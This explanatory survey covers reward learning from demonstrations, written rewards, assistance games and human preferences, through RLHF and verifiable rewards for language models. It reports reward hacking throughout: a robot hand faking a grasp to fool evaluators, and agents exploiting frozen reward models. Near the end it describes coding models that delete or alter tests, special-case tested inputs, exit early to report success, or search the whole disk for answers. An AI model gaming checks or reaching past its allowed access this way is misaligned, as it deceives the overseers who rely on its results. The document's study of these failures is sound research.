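In robotics, combining demonstrations with a sparse reward can replace a shaped reward that is difficult to write. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, trained a robot arm to insert objects into sockets. When they rewarded the arm for bringing the plug closer to its final position, it pressed the plug against the outside of the socket and never explored the opening. A better shaped reward had to guide the plug first to the opening and then inwards, with the two stages carefully balanced. The sparse reward they used with demonstrations was 10 for a fully inserted plug and 0 otherwise.

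Researchers guided a robot arm by hand through 100 demonstrations of each task, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. The demonstrations and their rewards stayed permanently in the replay buffer, but the method had no loss for copying the person's actions. On four simulated tasks, it learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. It beat the same algorithm without demonstrations, even when that algorithm had the shaped reward, and usually inserted the object in a quarter to half as many steps as the person had needed. One demonstration was enough for it to learn to insert a flexible clip. The method also worked on a physical robot, although the researchers ran it only twice. They told the robot where the socket was, so a program could check for success by calculating the clip's position.

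Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, tried the harder task of stacking up to six blocks in simulation. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and built on hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed runs with the goals they happened to reach. They also added a copying loss, but switched it off wherever the agent had found something better:

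L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖², summing only over demonstrated steps where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))

Here a is the person's action and π(s) is the agent's. If the agent estimates the person's action at 0.5 and its own at 0.7, it ignores the person's action on that step. Nair and colleagues call this a Q-filter. The filter depends on reasonably accurate estimates, and it gave mixed results on the taller towers.

The table shows success rates. The "sparse" reward requires every block to be in place, while the "per block" reward increases with each correctly placed block. In the last column, some practice runs started from states in the demonstrations.

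| Blocks and reward | Cloning | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Combined method | Combined, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 65% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3, sparse | 1% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4, sparse | not run | not run | 1% | 54% |
| 4, per block | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5, per block | not run | not run | 49% | 50% |
| 6, per block | not run | not run | 4% | 32% |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. Cloning the demonstrations first and then training with reinforcement learning was no better than cloning alone, because the agent started the second stage with a trained policy but an untrained value function. The first updates were based on meaningless value estimates and destroyed what the policy had learned.

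Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer was not enough either. Without the copying loss, an agent on the four-block task placed one more block and then stopped, because another attempt might have knocked the tower over and lost the reward it already had. The results for tall towers are tentative, because Nair and colleagues ran the four- and five-block tasks only twice per method and the six-block task once.

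### Starting near the end

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used a demonstration without training the agent to copy it. The player has to climb ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull to reach the game's first key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

The agent starts practising near the end of a recorded game. Once at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score for that part, the program moves the starting point slightly earlier. The agent has already learned to play most of what follows, so it has only a short new stretch to learn at each stage. Eventually it starts at the beginning of the game and no longer uses the recording.

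Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with two options for each, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. A random agent needs about 2²⁰ attempts, or a million, to succeed once. If it starts one choice from the end, it succeeds almost immediately. It can then learn the choice before that, and so on back to the start. The total number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of choices (20² = 400) instead of exponentially (2²⁰).

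The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Salimans and Chen were beginners at the game and recorded it with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500, compared with 4,740 for DQfD and 41,098 for the best earlier method in their comparison. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature its trainers hadn't known about.

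The method requires a simulator that can save the complete state of the game and restart from it, which is usually impossible with a physical robot. Training used 128 graphics processors for two weeks and about 50 billion frames, so the researchers could not repeat it to check its reliability. Disturbances also reduced the agent's average score, to 8,400 when it took a random action 1% of the time and to 10,000 when it repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Such disturbances reduce human scores too, but less. On two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole demonstration.

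### When human examples were unnecessary

Go is the best-known case where an agent did better without demonstrations. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games held back from training. They then trained a copy further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

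Their full program, AlphaGo, also searched ahead through possible moves. In this search, the original network was better than the improved one at suggesting which moves to examine. The researchers thought this was because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. But for judging who was winning, a network trained on the improved player's games worked better than one trained on the original player's games. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

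*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It searched ahead from each position and trained its network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

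That score exaggerates the benefit of avoiding human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. A fairer test trained two networks of the same design, one to predict human moves and the other by self-play. The network trained on human moves was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting them, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours.

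That test compared self-play with pure imitation. AlphaGo Master is closer to the combined methods in this section, since it started from human games and then learned by self-play, with the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the result doesn't show how much harm, if any, the human games did.

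Go has three advantages that most tasks lack. Its rules give a program a perfect simulator, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games at about 0.4 seconds per move. The rules also define the winner exactly, so the reward is the real goal. Finally, an agent that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent. Even a beginner therefore wins about half its games and gets a useful reward from every game, whereas a beginner at Montezuma's Revenge usually gets no reward.

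### Language models and robots since 2025

Mathematics with checkable answers shares some of these advantages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes two reasoning models trained from the same base model. One of them, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning from the start, with rewards for a correct final answer and for following the required format. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

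DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of readable worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, but the difference can't all be attributed to the worked examples, because R1 also went through further rounds of training that R1-Zero did not. The examples most clearly improved the style of the answers, which the reward for correctness didn't measure.

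R1-Zero also depends more on human data than AlphaGo Zero did. Its base model had already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text, including worked mathematics. A randomly initialised language model would almost never produce a correct answer for the reward to reinforce.

Robots still depend more heavily on demonstrations. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes a model that learned first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts, some of which people corrected as they happened. The reward came from people who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learned to predict how close the robot was to finishing, and the model learned to favour actions that improved this prediction. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved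 the failure rate.

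## Can a flawed written reward be read as evidence of what the designer wants?

Demonstrations did not fix the loophole in Road Runner's scoring. Another approach is to treat a flawed reward as evidence of the intended one, and to trust it only where the designer had reason to get it right.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from how designers work. A designer has some training environments in mind and writes a reward that produces good behaviour there. If w̃ is the list of weights in the written reward and w is the list in the intended one, their model is

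P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the feature totals that an agent trained on w̃ collects in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the value of its behaviour under the intended reward. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) is proportional to P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. The method resembles Bayesian IRL, but it uses a written reward as evidence instead of recorded actions.

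### The robot and the lava

In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect it to encounter lava, so her reward has no penalty for lava.

Suppose her training map has two routes, one with six cells of dirt and one with four cells of grass. She writes −1 for dirt, −2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep the calculation short, suppose her only alternative was a reward that would send the robot across the grass, and that β = 1.

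- If the intended weight on grass is −2, the routes are really worth −6 and −8. Alice would write the reward that leads over dirt with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 88%.
- If the intended weight is −1, the grass route is worth −4, and the probability drops to 12%.

If both weights were equally likely beforehand, the robot is now 88% sure of −2. But neither route crosses lava, so an intended lava weight of −10, 0 or 10 gives the same probabilities. Alice's 0 for lava therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava.

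The exponential for the dirt route is e⁻⁶ under both grass weights, so only Z, which accounts for the other rewards Alice could have written, separates them. Z is also the hard part to calculate, because a real designer has countless alternatives and the program must plan the robot's behaviour under each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths, as in maximum entropy IRL, so the robot acts as if it had received β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training.

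Averaging rewards over the posterior would hide the robot's uncertainty about lava, as it did with the carpet in Bayesian IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several possible sets of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case score across them. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and a new map offers a direct route through three cells of dirt and one of lava, or a detour through six cells of dirt. The direct route scores −3 on average but −13 in the worst case. The detour scores −6 whatever lava is worth, so the robot takes the detour.

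The zero point of the reward scale affects a worst-case rule's choices, but not those of an agent that maximises an average. In preliminary tests, the rule worked best when the researchers measured rewards relative to the robot's usual feature totals in training. It also worked better when the program picked the worst weights separately at each step, because no single sample then needed low weights for every kind of terrain.

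### Tests in Lavaland

The main experiment used random grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps also had 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava and compared cautious robots with robots that took the written reward literally.

In the two easier versions, the robot had a feature for each relevant kind of terrain or sensor reading. One version tested the robot on an unforeseen terrain, as in Alice's case. The other imitated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both versions, and in the second it headed for the target both sensors agreed on.

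In the harder versions, the robot had only 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no lava feature. When a program fitted the written reward directly to 1,000 measurements of safe terrain, the results were much the same as before. When the reward instead used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Programs generated all the written rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers make the kinds of errors assumed in the model.

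### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a version of this. Their program searches for the environment where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the intended reward. The designer checks the robot's behaviour there and revises the reward. In Alice's case, the program would show her a map with lava before the robot left the laboratory. In a simplified driving task, with simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found harder test cases and improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster. But the method can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so the simulator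 must already include lava.

The intended reward must also be among those the robot considers. If the robot in Lavaland described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would come close to what Alice wants, and the robot could be confident in a wrong reward.

A third difficulty is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward works well in training. The boat in CoastRunners learned the wrong behavior, driving in circles, in the same game it trained on. An agent using this method would take the circling as evidence that the designer wanted it.

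Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption. They keep the written reward and learn a correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

A person compares runs of an agent trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. Training keeps g close to zero when the written reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly. If the ranking is wrong, training tends to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better run's. For the boat, this would mean taking away points for circling.

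They tested the method on four tasks with known reward hacking. In one, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway ramp so that nobody could merge. In another, a reward that put too much weight on the cost of treatment led an agent to neglect a diabetic patient's health. On all four tasks, the method outperformed the reference policy and, within the number of comparisons allowed, matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. The comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, and each result is an average of only three runs. In the diabetes task, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the agent worse again.

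*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one. It does not ask a person questions or try to work out which reward is right.

### A game with a shared score

So far the person has supplied a reward or an answer, and the robot has interpreted it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the whole interaction as a two-player game in which the person and the robot both act. Both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot's aim is always to maximise the person's reward, so if it learns that the person wants coffee, it makes coffee for the person and does not start wanting coffee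 itself.

The person and the robot share a score, so the person gains by teaching the robot. In the paper's example, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who considers only the value of their own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02, but the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, the total value is 1 + 50 = 51 if the person makes one of each and 92(1 − θ) if they make two staples, so one of each is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. The same argument applies to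 paperclips, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, while an ordinary expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The researchers measured the gain from teaching in a grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the run, and the robot inferred a reward with maximum entropy IRL. It then continued alone from a random position. In one example, the ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost significantly less reward after teaching than after expert performance (p < 0.0001), and it inferred the reward more accurately.

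### If the person isn't teaching

These benefits depend on the robot knowing how the person behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a robot can be corrected because it expects the person to teach it. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks on the side, while shape B needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

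Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure of A. The person wants A and puts a block on the side. An ordinary IRL robot reasons that someone who wanted B would also do this half the time, so its belief in A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. It puts its block on top and builds B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block to the side and built B as well, so the person has no way to get A.

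A robot that assumes the person is teaching it will infer that someone who wanted B would have started on top to avoid confusion. If the person puts a block on the side, the robot therefore concludes that they want A, however unlikely A seemed before. But a person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will start on the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. The table shows the average score when the person wants A 20% of the time.

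| Robot | Person teaches | Person merely performs well |
|---|---|---|
| Expects teaching | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Expects ordinary performance | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this pattern is general. In any game with a shared score, a learner that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects ordinary performance, and it can do worse. They tested this with demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. The robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. When people were teaching, it still inferred the reward no more accurately than the one that expected ordinary performance. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach.

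Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that assumes the person is teaching it responds more to what they do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. This is a good argument when users know the convention, but the table shows that users who don't know it are worse off.

### Cost and scale

Solving these games also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a game can be rewritten as a problem for one decision-maker who can't see θ. In the nine-cell room with two possible charger positions, this problem has 9 × 2 = 18 states. Even so, the planner has to consider every belief the robot might hold, which quickly becomes impractical. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in games like the block example, where one free signal reveals the goal. Their algorithm then needs about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

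*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated one-step games in which the person's preference may change each round. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms run efficiently and, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems thought to be hard. The guarantee assumes that the assistant's actions don't influence the person's later preferences.

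A worst-case guarantee doesn't rule out good results in practice. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a person build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with about ten goals or fewer in most earlier work. An assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaGo Zero does.

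The table shows results with a simulated person. The two imitation methods copy the two usual first stages of training a language model.

| Assistant | Actions by the person | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the better-trained imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants when the simulated person was a model that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted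 their actions badly.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the same framework to language models deciding whether to ask a question or act. Their system, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a request and estimates how much an answer would improve the result. Suppose one reading has a probability of 60%, a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Acting on that reading immediately is worth 0.6 on average. A question that settles the meaning raises this to 1, so it is worth asking if the user's effort in answering counts for less than 0.4. If correcting a wrong result takes the user as little effort as answering a question, acting first is better, because 60% of the time no correction is needed.

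In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It looks only one question ahead, and a language model simulated the users.

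## Why did research turn to rewards learned from human judgements?

A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Few people can fly a model helicopter, and a robot with many joints and an unusual body may be too awkward for anyone to steer. But most people could watch either machine and tell whether it was doing well. An agent trained on judgements can also become better at the task than the judge, whereas one trained to copy demonstrations can improve on the demonstrator only slightly.

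### Training with two buttons

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent receives no other reward. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not learn when the trainer presses neither key, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

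An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up future rewards. A TAMER agent considers only the next signal it predicts from the trainer, because it assumes the trainer has already taken the action's consequences into account. Training is therefore a supervised learning problem, as in behavioural cloning, except that the labels are the trainer's judgements rather than demonstrated actions.

People also need time to react, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads the credit from each key press over several recent steps. In the mountain car task, the car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

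Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. One reinforcement learning method cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In the mountain car task, agents with human trainers did better than a well-tuned learner for the first five episodes and about equally well afterwards. Human judgements therefore gave a fast start, but most Tetris trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

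### Praise depends on what the learner usually does

TAMER assumes that a trainer's judgement of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving, although Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking online participants to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In its first two runs, the dog crossed the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best path, depending on the participant's group. In the third run, it took the detour for every group.

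Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that detour got an average rating of 9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best path. An ordinary reward function gives the same number for the same step, regardless of what the learner did before.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the advantage function:

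A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q and V are values under the learner's current policy. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. For a learner that always takes the worst route, V is 1 and the middle route has an advantage of 1. Once the learner always takes the best route, V is 3 and the middle route has an advantage of −1. The best route's advantage has fallen from 2 to 0, which fits earlier observations that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves. The match with the experiment is only approximate, because participants scolded the dog for repeating the detour, which should have had an advantage of zero.

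Their algorithm, COACH, uses each signal to change the policy directly. Praise makes an action more likely, scolding makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. In the same study, a TAMER agent could unlearn a behaviour when the trainer gave less praise. Treating praise as an ordinary reward is riskier still, because the agent may find a loop that keeps earning praise, as the bicycle agent did.

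In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

### Comparing short clips

Both methods need a trainer who watches while the agent learns, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice to play an Atari game well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network, the reward model, to score practice that nobody had watched. They describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

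The person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))]

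This is the maximum entropy formula for paths, applied to only two options. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in predicted reward.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 1.5 for clip 1 and 0.5 for clip 2. The difference is 1, so the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. The person picks clip 2. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, here −log 0.27 = 1.31. The slope of this loss is 0.73 with respect to clip 1's total and −0.73 with respect to clip 2's. If training could adjust the totals directly with a learning rate of 0.5, clip 1's would drop to 1.13 and clip 2's would rise to 0.87. The model would then give clip 2 a 43% chance instead of 27%. In practice, training changes the network's weights, so its predictions for similar clips change too.

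People sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%, and limits the effect of any one mistaken answer.

Labelling and training continue together:

1. The agent practises, using the reward model's predictions as its reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from this practice, and a person compares them.
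3. The program retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far.

The program trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat the same algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run.

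The best-known result is a backflip that a simulated robot learned from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, but the backflip it produced looked less elegant.

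The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned from their approval. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

### Adding demonstrations to comparisons

Comparing clips of an agent's behaviour helps little if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate recorded games, using deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), and then trained it with a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by preferring the clip with the higher game score, which let the researchers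 check the learned reward against the real one.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the method that combined demonstrations with human comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random play almost never scores. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator played poorly and the imitation loss kept pulling the agent back towards that play.

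The researchers also had a program label clips from the demonstrations as better than the agent's early clips. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore, but it hurt in Breakout because the demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

The table shows scores with these automatic labels. The last column is DQfD trained on the game's real score.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
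|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent did poorly in Seaquest partly because comparisons don't record how much better one option is than another. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the agent has to collect divers and bring them to the surface, which is worth more than shooting enemies, but it stayed underwater shooting.

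Comparisons made by real people usually worked about as well as the program's, but clearly worse in three games. The contractors were told to judge only the visible outcome, but they tried to help. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered most in Montezuma's Revenge.

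### What happens when the labelling stops

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside its reward model, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overrated.

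Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder version in Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

If labelling continues during training, people can mark down an exploit once it appears often enough in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. That is good evidence for labelling throughout training, but the method works only if the judge can recognise the exploit. In most of these experiments the judge was a program with access to the true score, so it would not have misjudged the robot hand.

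### The reward modelling programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this method into a research programme. They proposed training a reward model to capture what the user wants and using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They note that a yes-or-no answer may be as hard to check as to give unless it comes with an explanation.

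Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people can't judge unaided. In this method, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user to evaluate the next agent. To train an agent to write a novel, for example, the user might rely on other agents to summarise the plot and check the characters' development. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small errors by the helper agents would grow from one stage to the next. They also said that the method's greatest weakness was possibly that agents could exploit errors in the reward model.

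### Preference training of language models

The method came to be used mainly to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues, introduced InstructGPT. People compared alternative answers to a request instead of two clips. As *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first learned from example answers. A reward model then learned to predict which answers people preferred, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on it. This last stage used about 12 times as much computation as the training on examples. It also lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the researchers reduced this drop by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text.

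Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It keeps the logistic formula but replaces an answer's predicted reward with

β log [π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Like the frozen reward models in Atari, the standard version learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't generate new answers for people to correct.

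Developers use preference training for qualities that are hard to define, such as whether an answer is helpful or clear. But if people can't check an answer, they may reward one that merely sounds right, much as the evaluators rewarded the robot hand. Automatic measures can be wrong too. Ouyang and colleagues thank two researchers for pointing out that one such measure had overstated their models' gains in truthfulness. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how language models now also supply comparisons in place of people. A reward model trained on those comparisons may learn the other model's mistakes.

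### Programs as judges

In 2025 and 2026, hand-written rewards returned as automatic checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual order of training as demonstrations, then preferences, then tasks where a program checks the outcome. The last stage is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives an example that uses mathematics problems, along with instructions where a program can test whether they were followed.

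The rule can be very short. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, but it requires no paid human judges and no learned reward model that could be exploited. However, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it came from a sound derivation or a lucky guess.

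For programming, the check is usually a set of hidden tests. Gui describes how developers build these tasks from real projects by restoring the code to its state before a bug was fixed, giving the model a description of the bug, and rewarding it if tests that used to fail now pass. Known exploits include deleting or changing the tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and making the program exit early and report success. Gui also recorded models trying to recover the answers. When a model stayed stuck, it widened its search from the project's later history to its raw storage and then the whole disk.

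Training a model to have good values beforehand may not stop this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took models with such "character training" and trained them further in exploitable coding environments. The researchers then gave them tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the cheating.

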